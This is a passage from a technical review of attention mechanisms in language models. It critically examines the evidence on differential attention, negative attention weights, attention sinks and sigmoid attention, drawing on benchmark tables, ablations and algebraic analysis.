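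The differential model's advantage in this test is clear overall, but the figure for any one position isn't reliable, because each combination of length and position had only 50 samples. The ordinary model's average fell to 0.50 at 40k tokens, rose to 0.78 at 56k and fell again at 64k. With 32k tokens and the answer at the very start, the ordinary model scored 0.88 and the differential model 0.44.

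Ye and colleagues also measured how much attention went to the answer and how much to the irrelevant text around it.

| Position of the answer in the text | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the answer, ordinary | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Attention to the answer, differential | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Attention noise, ordinary | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
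| Attention noise, differential | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

When the answer was at the start of the context, attention to it rose about ninefold. Subtraction with a λ of 0.8 can account for at most a fivefold increase, so training probably also changed the underlying softmax weights. The noise figures are harder to interpret because differential weights can be negative. A total of 0.01 could mean that irrelevant tokens get almost no weight, or that their positive and negative weights offset each other. Ye and colleagues don't explain how they counted negative weights.

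### Hallucination, examples in the prompt and outliers

If models hallucinate partly because they attend to the wrong text, reducing attention noise should reduce hallucination. Ye and colleagues tested this on three summarisation and three question-answering datasets in which the input contained the correct facts. They had GPT-4o compare each output with a reference answer and judge whether the output was accurate and free of hallucination.

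| Dataset | Task | Ordinary | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | summarisation | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| CNN/DM | summarisation | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| MultiNews | summarisation | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Qasper | questions on one document | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| HotpotQA | questions on several documents | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 2WikiMQA | questions on several documents | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Each score comes from only 100 samples, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7 points. Only the gain on MultiNews is clearly larger than that. But all six differences are in the same direction, and their average is 11 points with a standard error of about 3, so random sampling is unlikely to explain them.

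The differential model also made better use of examples in its prompt. On four classification tasks, with up to 64k tokens of examples, its average accuracy was 5.2 to 21.6 points higher. Shuffling the examples changed its accuracy less. After further training on 20 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics, it scored 11.3 points higher across eight mathematics tests.

These results all come from the same two 3-billion-parameter models or later versions of them. If one of the original training runs went unusually well or badly, it would skew every comparison.

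Differential attention also reduced outliers, most of all in the attention logits, where the largest value fell from 318 to 39, as expected from the arithmetic of Case A. When Ye and colleagues stored the logits in 4 bits, the differential model scored about 25 points higher than the ordinary one on HellaSwag. The largest hidden value fell less, from 3,609 to 1,688. In Sun and colleagues' models, an output gate reduced the largest hidden value from 3,818 to about 200. The gate may have had a larger effect because it lets heads output values near zero, while the first version of differential attention normalises every head's output.

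### Which parts matter

Ye and colleagues trained several variants with 1.4 billion parameters and measured prediction error separately for two groups of tokens. "Repeated" tokens complete a phrase that has already appeared in the text, so the model could look them up. The other group contains tokens that the model can't look up, along with very frequent ones.

| Model | Overall error | Repeated tokens | Other tokens |
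|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 16 heads | 3.087 | 0.898 | 3.272 |
| Ordinary, 8 wider heads | 3.088 | 0.899 | 3.273 |
| Ordinary, 8 wider heads, normalised | 3.086 | 0.899 | 3.271 |
| Differential, 8 heads | 3.062 | 0.880 | 3.247 |
| Differential, not normalised | 3.122 | 0.911 | 3.309 |
| Differential, λ₀ = 0.8 in every layer | 3.065 | 0.883 | 3.250 |
| Differential, λ₀ = 0.5 in every layer | 3.066 | 0.882 | 3.251 |

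Halving the number of heads and normalising their outputs made almost no difference to the ordinary model, so neither explains the differential model's gain. The starting value of λ also made little difference. Without normalisation, however, the differential model's training became unstable and its error was worse than the ordinary model's. Normalisation helped the ordinary mixture-of-experts model of Qiu and colleagues far more, giving about two-thirds of the improvement from a gate, so its effect evidently depends on the rest of the model.

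The split between the two groups only partly fits the noise-reduction account. If differential attention helped mainly by finding earlier information, repeated tokens should gain the most. Their error fell by 2.0 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for other tokens, but the absolute drop was smaller, at 0.018 compared with 0.025. Other tokens are also far more numerous, so they account for most of the overall improvement.

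### Version 2

*Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) redesigns differential attention to address two practical problems. The first version generated text slowly because it had to load the stored value vectors twice for each new token. It also tended to become unstable late in large training runs with high learning rates.

They traced the instability to the normalisation of each head's output. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens with unrelated value vectors of length one, its output has a length of about 1/√n. Normalisation then multiplies the output by about √n, which is about 90 for 8,192 tokens, and the gradients grow accordingly.

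Version 2 makes three changes:

- **Query heads.** It doubles the number of query heads but keeps the original number of key-value heads. The two heads in a pair use the same keys and values and differ only in their queries. After the subtraction, the output has its usual size, so the output matrix stays the same.
- **The multiplier.** Each pair of heads computes its own λ for each query token, by passing a learned linear function of the token's vector through a sigmoid. This keeps λ between zero and one.
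- **Normalisation.** It no longer normalises each head's output. Ye and colleagues had added this step mainly because of the longer value vectors and the shared λ, and version 2 has neither.

These changes let a head output almost nothing. In Case B, if both queries produce uniform weights and λ is 0.95, the total weight is 0.05 and nothing restores the output's length. Under the same assumption of unrelated values of length one, an ordinary head's output has a length between 1/√n and 1, while version 2 allows lengths from just above zero to just below √2. The length approaches √2 when a head attends fully to one token and subtracts another. Ye and colleagues found that the important change is lowering the minimum to zero. They say this helps eliminate attention sinks, but they give no measurements of sinks.

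Rearranging the formula reveals how close version 2 is to an output gate. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs that the two heads in a pair would produce separately. Then

y₁ − λy₂ = (1 − λ)y₁ + λ(y₁ − y₂)

If the two queries are identical, y₁ − y₂ is zero and the result is an ordinary head multiplied by 1 − λ. Since λ is a sigmoid of the query token's vector, so is 1 − λ. Version 2 therefore includes the per-head output gate of Qiu and colleagues as a special case.

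The extra term also lets the head respond to whether any key matches, which an output gate can't do. Suppose the first query favours a matching key and the second spreads its weight evenly, with λ at 0.87. Without a match (Case B), both sets of weights are uniform, and the weights left after subtraction total 0.13. With a match (Case A), the relevant token keeps a weight of 0.128 and the irrelevant tokens together get 0.002. The same λ works in both cases because the keys determine whether the two sets cancel. The example is favourable because the second query has to reproduce the pattern of the noise.

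### The evidence for version 2

Ye and colleagues tested version 2 on larger models than those used to test version 1, including a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. After 1 trillion tokens, prediction error was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than with ordinary attention. They also saw smaller outliers and fewer spikes in training error, particularly at learning rates that made the ordinary model unstable.

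Ye and colleagues published these results as a short article while the training runs were still going, without benchmark scores or tests on long texts. They promised a more formal report once the experiments finished, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The retrieval and hallucination results therefore apply only to the first version.

The article describes four ablations, but only in words.

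| Change | Prediction error | Stability of training |
|---|---|---|
| Paired heads use different keys and values | Higher | Much worse |
| Plain subtraction, without λ | Higher | Similar |
| λ without the sigmoid, so it has no limits | Higher | Worse, but better than with different keys and values |
| Ordinary transformer with 1.5 times as many heads | Higher | Not described |

Subtraction can cancel noise only if both heads use the same values, which explains why giving each head its own values works so badly. At the start of training, the two heads in a pair are still similar, so plain subtraction makes the outputs too small.

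An ordinary transformer with twice as many heads could in theory learn the subtraction by giving the two heads in each pair opposite output matrices. Ye and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to find this exact arrangement. Building in the subtraction also halves the output matrix, which removes about a quarter of all attention parameters in their setup. When they gave the ordinary model 1.5 times the usual number of heads to match the parameter count, it still had a higher error than the differential model.

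The article lists off-by-one softmax, the sink logit and output gates as other ways to let a head's output approach zero, but the ablations include none of them. Output gates alone have produced gains of a similar size, so the 0.02 to 0.03 gain could come largely from letting heads stay silent, with little from cancelling noise.

### Tests in other models

There is little independent evidence for the original claims, partly because Ye and colleagues had not released their trained models by the time of *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025). That paper had to train a new model to study how the first version works, and found that this version needed much more computation and memory in practice than expected from its parameter count.

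*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), by Microsoft and Stanford researchers, has the most useful outside comparison of long-text retrieval. It isn't fully independent, since the researchers thank two of the people who developed differential attention for discussions and a third for early code. They trained 1-billion-parameter models that combine attention with state space layers, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory. On eight retrieval tasks with 32k tokens of text, the models averaged 47.6 percent accuracy with differential attention and 42.9 percent without it.

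With differential attention, accuracy rose from 83.2 to 99.8 percent on the simplest task, which has one fact to find, and from 54.6 to 64.6 percent on the easiest task with distractors. It barely changed on the two harder tasks with distractors, or when the model had to answer several queries (12.7 and 12.8 percent). By contrast, the differential model had a large lead on the original test with six hidden sentences, which also asked for more than one answer. Most attention layers in the differential hybrid model reach back 512 tokens, compared with 256 in the other hybrid, so the subtraction may not be responsible for the whole gain. Both models averaged 52.17 percent on short texts, and the differential model trained 18 percent more slowly.

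The same researchers trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model with differential attention on 5 trillion tokens. Its training error diverged severely until they added two forms of regularisation. They don't blame the attention layers, and they had used less careful training settings than for their smaller models. But the divergence is consistent with the late instability that led to version 2.

### Fewer heads for noise

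The first version of differential attention gives as many resources to the weights it subtracts as to the weights it keeps. Motif Technologies questioned this balance in *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025), which lets several "signal" heads (whose weights are kept) share one "noise" head (whose weights are subtracted). The paper compares models that each have about 900 million parameters and 48 heads, split between signal and noise heads in different ratios.

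A ratio of three signal heads to one noise head worked best, but it raised the average score on seven tests only from 36.8 to 37.1. Ratios of 2:1 and 5:1 were slightly worse than an equal split, and 11:1 was clearly worse. Because the differences are small and show no clear trend between 1:1 and 5:1, the results mainly suggest that a model can use far fewer noise heads without scoring much lower.

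A second experiment enlarged a trained model from 400 million to about 1.6 billion parameters by copying its weights, then continued training. Copying signal heads but not noise heads, for a 4:1 ratio of signal to noise heads, raised the average score by 2.5 percent relative to an equal split. That model also had 40 heads instead of 32, and about half of the gain came from one mathematics test on which all the models did poorly. Neither experiment included ordinary softmax attention, so neither tests whether subtraction itself helps.

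*Motif 3* (2026) includes that comparison for Motif's later design, which has 64 signal heads and 16 noise heads per layer. Like version 2, the design lets the two kinds of heads share keys and values and computes λ for each token and signal head. It adds an output gate after the subtraction. In models with about 10 billion parameters, it reached a prediction error of 3.2 with 9.2 percent fewer training tokens than multi-head latent attention, a form of softmax attention that compresses keys and values to save memory. That saving is about a quarter of the 36 percent reported for the first version, and some of it may come from the output gate.

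Among other variants, *Shared DIFF Transformer* (2025) uses fewer parameters by deriving both sets of queries and keys from common matrices, with a small learned correction for each set. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) combines subtraction with a threshold meant to set most attention weights to exactly zero.

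## Whether the subtraction removes noise or adds negative weights

The results above don't show why differential attention helps. According to *Differential Transformer*, both sets of weights in a head contain the same noise, so subtracting one from the other leaves a sparse pattern centred on the relevant tokens. But subtraction also allows negative weights, which softmax can't produce, and these could be the source of the gains instead.

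If the subtraction removes noise, the two sets of weights should be more similar on irrelevant tokens than on relevant ones, and most of the final weights should be close to zero.

Agreement matters because subtraction cancels only what the two sets share. Each irrelevant token's weight consists of the average for such tokens plus a deviation from it. The averages are positive in both sets, so subtraction shrinks them. If the deviations have the same variance in both sets and a correlation of ρ, subtraction multiplies their variance by

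1 + λ² − 2λρ

With λ at 0.8, this factor is 0.04 if the deviations match exactly, 1 if their correlation is 0.4, and 1.64 if they are unrelated. Subtraction therefore makes the deviations larger when their correlation is below 0.4. *Contrastive Attention Mitigates Spectral Bias in Spiking Transformers* (2026) proves that subtraction always improves the signal-to-noise ratio, assuming that the two sets share their noise.

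The same arithmetic applies to small disturbances in the input. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) argues that subtraction cancels disturbances that shift both sets of attention weights in the same direction, and that this protection builds up over many layers. Shifts in opposite directions add up instead, which makes a single layer more fragile. If the two shifts are equal in size and λ is 0.8, the combined shift is between 0.2 and 1.8 times the size of either one.

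### What the weights look like after training

Kong, Jang and Kwak tested both predictions in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*. They trained a 400-million-parameter model of the first version on about 30 billion tokens, then compared the two sets of weights in each head. The sets were similar overall but much less so on the 5 percent of tokens that received the most attention.

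This fits the first prediction, but Kong and colleagues identified important tokens by their attention weights, not by whether they were useful. If they ranked tokens by the final weights, the top tokens would tend to be those on which the two sets disagree, because a large difference produces a large final weight.

The second prediction did worse. Outside the bottom layers, the differential model had fewer near-zero weights than ordinary softmax attention, and its entropy was higher. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, and is zero if one token gets all of it. Many tokens had negative weights, so offsetting may explain part of the very low noise totals in *Differential Transformer*.

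Attention sinks complicate the comparison because they make an ordinary head look sparse even when no token is relevant. In Case A (one relevant token and 1,000 irrelevant ones), entropy is 6.4 with softmax and 3.1 after subtracting a uniform set of weights scaled by λ = 0.8. In Case B (1,001 irrelevant tokens), an ordinary head that puts 99 percent of its weight on a sink has an entropy of 0.13. A differential model could therefore cancel noise well and still have higher average entropy than an ordinary one, because it relies less on sinks.

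*Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) found that an ordinary model with 1.2 billion parameters gave most of its attention to special tokens and punctuation, while a differential model moved much of it to other tokens.

Kobyzev and colleagues also found higher entropy with differential attention, but their way of measuring it nearly guarantees this result. Entropy requires positive numbers, so they subtracted the lowest weight from all the others before calculating it. Suppose a head gives one token 0.5, another −0.1 and 998 others zero. After this step, the 998 ignored tokens account for 99 percent of the total, so a very sparse pattern looks almost uniform. Kong and colleagues used absolute values, which avoids the problem.

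*DnA* (2026), which proposes a competing method, shows attention maps from image models. In these maps, differential attention improves on softmax but still leaves substantial background noise.

### What a negative weight can do

If λ is too large, thousands of irrelevant tokens can each get a tiny negative weight that serves no purpose. A large negative weight on one token is more interesting.

In the incomplete sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". A head that copies names would make the model more likely to predict the names it attends to. With weights of 0.5 on Mary and 0.02 on John, the head supports "Mary" and has almost no effect on "John". If other parts of the model already favour "John" because it appears twice, this head can't undo that. With a weight of −0.3 on John, the head would make "John" less likely while still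 supporting "Mary".

A single softmax head can't easily promote one name and suppress the other. Its value and output matrices, together called the OV circuit, determine what it writes for each token, and the attention weight only sets how much. Either the OV circuit would have to tell the names apart by their contents, or the model would need another head.

Kong and colleagues show examples of this kind. Their differential model gives negative weights to the name that should not be the answer and, in sarcastic sentences, to expressions that aren't meant literally. The ordinary model gives these misleading tokens high positive weights. The examples are suggestive, but they are few and don't establish that the negative weights caused the correct answers.

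Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights*, had already argued that signed weights make heads more flexible. Their mechanism, Cog Attention, produces them without a second set of weights:

aⱼ = sign(sⱼ) exp(|sⱼ|) / (exp(|s₁|) + … + exp(|sₙ|))

A strongly negative logit now gives a token a large negative weight, whereas softmax would give it almost none. One head can therefore copy some tokens and delete others. But Cog Attention doesn't let a head abstain, because the absolute weights still add up to one (unless a logit is exactly zero). In Case B, where all the logits are −4, the head would *subtract* the average of the irrelevant values instead of adding it. Lv and colleagues found that Cog Attention worked better when the first layer kept ordinary softmax.

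A more direct test is to remove only the negative weights. *XCTFormer* (2026) set them to zero in a time-series model, which made performance about 1.3 percent worse. That model gets its signs from a learned mask that starts with about half its entries negative, so the result may not carry over to differential attention in language models.

### More varied heads and smoother training

Kong and colleagues also found that the heads of their differential model were less redundant. The heads had more distinct attention patterns and outputs, and contributed more equally to the result. Because the first version has fewer, wider heads, Kong and colleagues trained an ordinary model with the same arrangement. Its attention patterns were still redundant, which rules out the number of heads as the explanation.

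This control doesn't rule out attention sinks. Suppose two softmax heads each put 80 percent of their weight on the first token and the rest on relevant tokens, with no overlap between the two heads' relevant tokens. The cosine distance between their patterns is only 0.06. Without the sink it would be 1, even though each head would still attend to the same relevant tokens. Sinks affect the comparison of outputs less, because a sink's value vector is usually tiny.

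They also examined the curvature of the training error, which shows how the error changes as the parameters move. Negative curvature can make early training harder, and the differential model had it in far fewer directions than the ordinary model. This advantage mostly disappeared when they fixed λ instead of letting the model learn it, and training became less stable. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning this scale, regardless of whether the subtraction removes noise or adds negative weights. The finding also needs to be reconciled with the late instability that led Ye and colleagues to redesign the mechanism, although those runs were much larger and used high learning rates.

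### Adding a subtraction to a finished model

Kong and colleagues used their findings to design DEX, which modifies a model that has already been trained. It leaves the softmax weights in place and changes the head's output y:

y′ = y − λDy

D is a learned matrix. DEX modifies half the heads in each layer, chosen for their high entropy, and raises λ gradually from zero. Training used 887 million tokens and updated only D, λ and the key, value and output matrices.

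The table gives average scores on eleven standard tests. "Best alternative" is the highest average among the standard fine-tuning methods run on the same text. The last three columns leave out one test, WSC, and "best alternative" there is the highest average on the remaining ten.

| Model | Original | Best alternative | DEX | Original, no WSC | Best alternative, no WSC | DEX, no WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
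| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 51.8 | 52.1 | 54.4 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 54.5 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 56.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 62.2 | 61.1 | 62.4 | 62.7 | 62.6 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 60.2 | 61.9 | 64.2 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 67.6 | 69.3 | 69.6 | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 |

DEX has the best average for every model, but its entire lead over the alternatives comes from WSC, a set of yes-or-no questions about what a pronoun refers to. Kong and colleagues credit the gain on WSC to a better ability to reject wrong candidates, but the scores suggest that DEX may only have changed which answer a model gives by default. Giving the same answer to every question would score either 36.5 or 63.5, depending on the answer. All four small models in a separate comparison scored exactly 36.5, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama went from 37.5 without DEX to exactly 63.5 with it.

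With DEX, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding one of eight facts hidden in a long text also rose from 66.9 to 78.3 percent. The baseline is the original model, so some of the gain could come from the extra training on 32k-token sequences.

Even if the gains are real, they say little about why differential attention works. The next step in the layer multiplies y′ by the head's output matrix O, and

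O(y − λDy) = [O(I − λD)]y

where I is the identity matrix. The expression in square brackets is just another output matrix. After training, a DEX head is therefore exactly equivalent to an ordinary softmax head, with no negative weights and no change to any token's share of the attention. Any improvement must come from how DEX guides training.

Kong and colleagues report that attention to the hidden fact rose from 0.06 to 0.19, but these are "effective" weights, which they calculated by finding the weights on the original values that best reproduce the new output. When a text has more tokens than a value vector has entries, many sets of weights give the same output. The calculation picks one of these sets, which could differ from the real softmax weights even if D were zero.

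### Averaging instead of subtracting

Kobyzev and colleagues object that subtraction can remove too much attention. Earlier studies found that models perform worse when they lose access to special tokens such as the opening marker. Yet in models with 125 million parameters, an average of 41 percent of differential heads and 50 percent of heads with Cog Attention gave the opening marker a negative weight.

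The objection is weaker than it looks because those studies removed the marker from models that had learned to use it as a sink. Models with output gates lose most of their sinks during training without predicting worse. A negative weight on the marker does little harm if the marker's value vector is close to zero.

The Integral Transformer is an alternative to subtraction. It divides each query and key into S shorter pieces, computes a logit from each pair of pieces, and applies softmax to the average of these logits, which keeps all the weights positive. This design is based on the assumption that noise is random variation between the logits, which averaging should reduce.

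The algebra casts doubt on this account. The dot products of the pieces add up to the dot product of the full vectors, q · k. Each piece has d/S entries, so its logit is divided by √(d/S), and the average is

(1/S) × (q · k) / √(d/S) = (q · k / √d) / √S

Apart from position encoding, this is ordinary attention with every logit divided by √S. With the default of eight pieces, the relevant token's logit in Case A would fall from 5 to 1.8 and its weight from 13 to 0.6 percent. A model can learn larger queries to compensate, but the result is then equivalent to ordinary attention.

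Even so, the Integral Transformer had the best average score across eight standard tests. Kobyzev and colleagues trained the smaller models on 28 billion tokens and the larger ones on 128 billion.

| Attention | 125M, top half of layers | 125M, all layers | 1.2B, top half of layers | 1.2B, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 39.8 | – | 47.2 |
| Cog | 40.3 | 40.1 | – | – |
| Differential | 40.5 | 40.3 | 47.6 | – |
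| Integral | 41.2 | 40.6 | 48.9 | 48.2 |

Cog Attention came within 0.2 points of differential attention, although it has no second set of weights to cancel shared noise. If the differences between models were reliable, this would favour negative weights as the explanation. But the Integral Transformer gained more than either model without negative weights or any real change to the form of attention. Its gains must come from the initial scale of the logits, the position encoding or chance, and any of these could also explain the small differences between the other models.

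Kobyzev and colleagues also tested the larger models on long texts, extending their context from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens without further training. The differential model scored below the ordinary one on 11 of 16 tasks, including all four whose datasets also appeared in the original hallucination tests. Most scores were very low, so this is weak evidence about models trained for long texts.

### Whether ordinary heads could learn the subtraction

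An ordinary transformer with enough heads can already produce negative net weights. Suppose two softmax heads share their keys and values and have outputs y₁ and y₂. If the output matrix of one is O and that of the other is −λO, together they add

Oy₁ − λOy₂ = O(y₁ − λy₂)

to the residual stream. This is a differential head, apart from the normalisation in the first version. With a fixed λ, subtraction therefore doesn't let a layer compute anything that twice as many ordinary heads couldn't.

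Ye and colleagues doubt that training would produce two exactly opposite output matrices. Exact opposites aren't necessary, though, because any negative multiple of O gives a differential head with some value of λ, and a rough match would still cancel much of the noise. But the matrices have to point in nearly opposite directions across thousands of entries, and nothing in ordinary training pairs them up.

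Ordinary models learn heads that work against each other. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) studies heads that help a model infer a task from examples in its prompt. "Writers" push towards the correct answer and "cancellers" push against it. Writers put 34 to 52 percent of their attention on the example answers. Cancellers put 9 to 17 percentage points less there and more on the formatting at the start of the prompt, as a head that subtracts background noise might. But in 20 of 27 cases, most of a canceller's effect came from the examples and the question, so cancellers seem to suppress specific content and not just background.

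The ablations by Ye and colleagues don't settle the matter either. Their comparison with a model that has 1.5 times the usual number of heads shows that the built-in subtraction uses parameters more efficiently, but not what a model with twice the heads would learn. A model with twice the heads still couldn't copy version 2 exactly, because version 2 computes λ separately for each token, while an output matrix is the same for every token. A fairer comparison would be with a model that has twice the heads and an output gate on each, and so lacks only the built-in pairing, but Ye and colleagues don't report one. They argue that version 2 would be worth using even if it only matched an ordinary model's error, as long as it trained more stably or produced fewer outliers.

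## Sigmoid attention: scoring each token on its own

Differential attention still uses softmax to build each of its two sets of weights, so the tokens within a set compete for a fixed total. Sigmoid attention removes this competition by passing each logit through a sigmoid separately:

aⱼ = σ(sⱼ + b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sⱼ − b))

The bias b is the same for every token. With b fixed, a token's weight depends only on the query and that token's own key, whatever the other tokens are. Each weight lies between zero and one, so the total can be anywhere from zero to n, the number of visible tokens. (Output gates also use a sigmoid, but they apply it after softmax has already set the weights.)

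Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, the main study of this method, recommend a bias of −log n. The weight then becomes

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(sⱼ) + n)

Softmax has the same numerator but divides by the sum of all the exponentials. If every logit is zero, both formulas give each token a weight of about 1/n.

### The two cases again

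The table shows the weight on the relevant token and the combined weight on the irrelevant ones, with b = −log 1,001 for the sigmoid.

| Logits | Softmax: relevant | Softmax: irrelevant | Sigmoid: relevant | Sigmoid: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B: 1,001 irrelevant tokens at −4 | – | 1 | – | 0.018 |
| Case A: relevant token at 5, 1,000 others at 0 | 0.129 | 0.871 | 0.129 | 0.998 |
| Case A, relevant token raised to 10 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0.998 |
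| Case A, others lowered to −4 | 0.890 | 0.110 | 0.129 | 0.018 |

In Case B the head is nearly silent. It stays nearly silent in longer texts if the bias is −log n, where n is the number of tokens, because n tokens that each score −4 then have a total weight of about exp(−4) for any n. With a sink logit, the total weight on those tokens grows with n.

Attention noise remains in Case A, and a sigmoid head can't reduce it by raising the relevant token's logit. In a softmax head, raising that logit takes weight away from all the other tokens. In a sigmoid head, the noise stays at 0.998, so the relevant token's share can never exceed about half. The head has to lower the irrelevant tokens' logits instead. Lowering them to −4 gives the relevant token 88 percent of the total weight, almost the same share as under softmax.

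Scoring tokens independently helps when several are relevant. With ten relevant tokens at logit 5 in Case A, softmax gives each a weight of 0.060, whereas the sigmoid gives each 0.128. Neither formula filters the contents of a value vector.

### No sink up to a billion parameters

Because its total weight can approach zero, a sigmoid head doesn't need a sink to stay silent, and Ran-Milo's proof applies to neither sigmoid nor ReLU attention. Gu and colleagues had already found that sinks nearly disappeared from small models with unnormalised sigmoid weights. They also trained two models with 1 billion parameters, one with softmax and one with sigmoid attention. Sinks appeared in 45.1 percent of heads with softmax and 2.5 percent with the sigmoid, and the sigmoid model had no massive activations. They divided the sigmoid weights by their total before counting sinks, so the low figure isn't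 just due to small weights.

The sigmoid changed prediction error slightly, lowering it from 3.73 to 3.70 in the small models but raising it from 3.07 to 3.10 at 1 billion parameters.

### Large outputs early in training

Earlier attempts at sigmoid attention often performed worse than softmax, which Ramapuram and colleagues attribute to very large attention outputs at the start of training. Without a bias, a logit of zero gives a weight of one half, so 4,096 tokens with zero logits would have a total weight of 2,048, compared with 1 under softmax. In speech recognition models, the norm of the attention outputs was 20,000 to 80,000 with sigmoid and 200 with softmax.

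They propose three remedies:

- **A negative bias.** Setting b to −log n brings the total weight back to about 1 at the start. In small language models trained on at most 512 tokens, stability improved as they lowered a constant bias from −1 to −10, but −15 made predictions worse. The formula would give −6.2 for that length.
- **ALiBi.** This method of encoding position subtracts a penalty from each logit that grows with the token's distance, so most weights start near zero.
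- **Hybrid-norm.** This adds a normalisation step to the output of attention.

Hybrid-norm partly undoes the sigmoid's ability to let heads stay silent. If it normalises each head's output separately, a head that has lowered all its weights still produces an output of the usual length, as in the first version of differential attention. If it normalises all the heads in a layer together, one head can stay silent while others are active, but they can't all be silent at once.

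Ramapuram and colleagues also normalise the queries and keys, which made language model training much less sensitive to the learning rate with both sigmoid and softmax attention.

### How well it matches softmax

The language models range from 85 million to 7 billion parameters. With 85 million parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, the sigmoid model had the same training error as the softmax model. The table gives the larger models' average scores on nine standard tests, using the better score where Ramapuram and colleagues trained the sigmoid model both with and without a bias. RoPE, the position encoding in Llama 2, rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions.

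| Parameters | Context | Position encoding | Hybrid-norm | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2,048 | ALiBi | no | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| 1B | 2,048 | RoPE | no | 50.6 | 48.3 |
| 1B | 2,048 | ALiBi | yes | 50.9 | 49.4 |
| 1B | 4,096 | ALiBi | no | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| 1B | 4,096 | ALiBi | yes | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| 1B | 4,096 | RoPE | yes | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| 7B | 4,096 | ALiBi | yes | 59.0 | 59.6 |

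Ramapuram and colleagues conclude that sigmoid attention matches softmax. This is true of the ALiBi models they highlight, after hybrid-norm fixed some instability at 4,096 tokens. But softmax did better in both comparisons that used RoPE, and at 2,048 tokens the best softmax model scored 1.4 points higher than the best sigmoid model. Hybrid-norm raised the sigmoid model's score at 4,096 tokens but not at 2,048, so differences of about a point may partly be chance. The results show that sigmoid attention can come close to softmax with careful tuning, but they don't show that it can replace softmax in an existing design without some loss.

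Softmax and sigmoid attention need the same number of arithmetic operations, but the sigmoid can run faster because it doesn't have to find the maximum and the sum over all visible tokens, which saves memory traffic. On Nvidia's H100 chips, the team's FlashSigmoid code ran the attention step 17 percent faster than FlashAttention-2, a widely used softmax implementation, when running a trained model, and 6.5 percent faster during training. For a complete image model, the savings were about 8 percent when running the model and 4 percent during training. The language models trained 1.12 to 1.25 times as fast with the sigmoid, but neither version used FlashAttention, so the comparison is with slower softmax code.

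### Texts longer than those in training

In the language models, Ramapuram and colleagues set n in the bias −log n to the maximum context length, so the bias is the same for every query token. If n = 4,096 and all logits are zero before the bias is added, a query token that can attend to 100 tokens gives them a total weight of 0.024, while the last token in the context, which can attend to all 4,096, gives them a total of about 1.

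The same fixed bias becomes too weak if the text is longer than those used in training. Suppose a head trained with b = −log 1,001 reads Case A with 10,000 irrelevant tokens. The relevant token keeps its weight of 0.129, but the noise grows to 10. If b is adjusted to the length, the noise stays at 1 and the relevant token's weight falls to 0.015. The relevant token's share is about 1 percent either way, but the fixed bias also makes the whole output much larger than any the later layers received in training. It also makes it harder for a head to stay silent, since the total weight in Case B would rise to 1.8 at 100,000 tokens.

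The speech experiments show how serious this can be. Ramapuram and colleagues trained on clips that averaged 10 to 15 seconds and tested on recordings longer than 30 seconds. One sigmoid version set n to each clip's length, and another learned a single bias per layer, starting from −10. The table gives the percentage of words transcribed wrongly. A conformer is a transformer with added convolutions, and CAPE is another position encoding.

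| Model | Softmax | Sigmoid, b = −log n | Sigmoid, learned b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CAPE | 9.1 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| Transformer, ALiBi | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Transformer, RoPE | 9.5 | 8.6 | 21.8 |
| Conformer, RoPE | 7.1 | 10.2 | 54.9 |

The learned bias failed on long recordings only with RoPE. ALiBi may prevent this failure because most of the additional tokens are far away and get very low logits. That doesn't explain why the model didn't fail with CAPE either, so the bias can't be the only cause. In the conformer, even a bias that changed with sequence length did clearly worse than softmax.

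*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) identifies another possible cause, although it tested linear attention, which uses the raw logits divided by the length, rather than sigmoid attention. A one-head model with RoPE had to retrieve the token at a fixed distance from the query. Training determines the scores only at the distances it covers, and at new distances they can take almost any value. Linear attention adds these stray scores straight to the output, so it failed on longer sequences. Softmax normalises over all positions, so its output depends on the margin between the target's score and the rest. A sigmoid would cap each stray weight at one, but thousands of them could still add up.

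Limiting how far back a head can attend would avoid the problem of a growing n. The survey by Su and colleagues describes one such method, SWAT, which combines an elementwise sigmoid with attention to a sliding window of recent tokens.

### What the theorems guarantee

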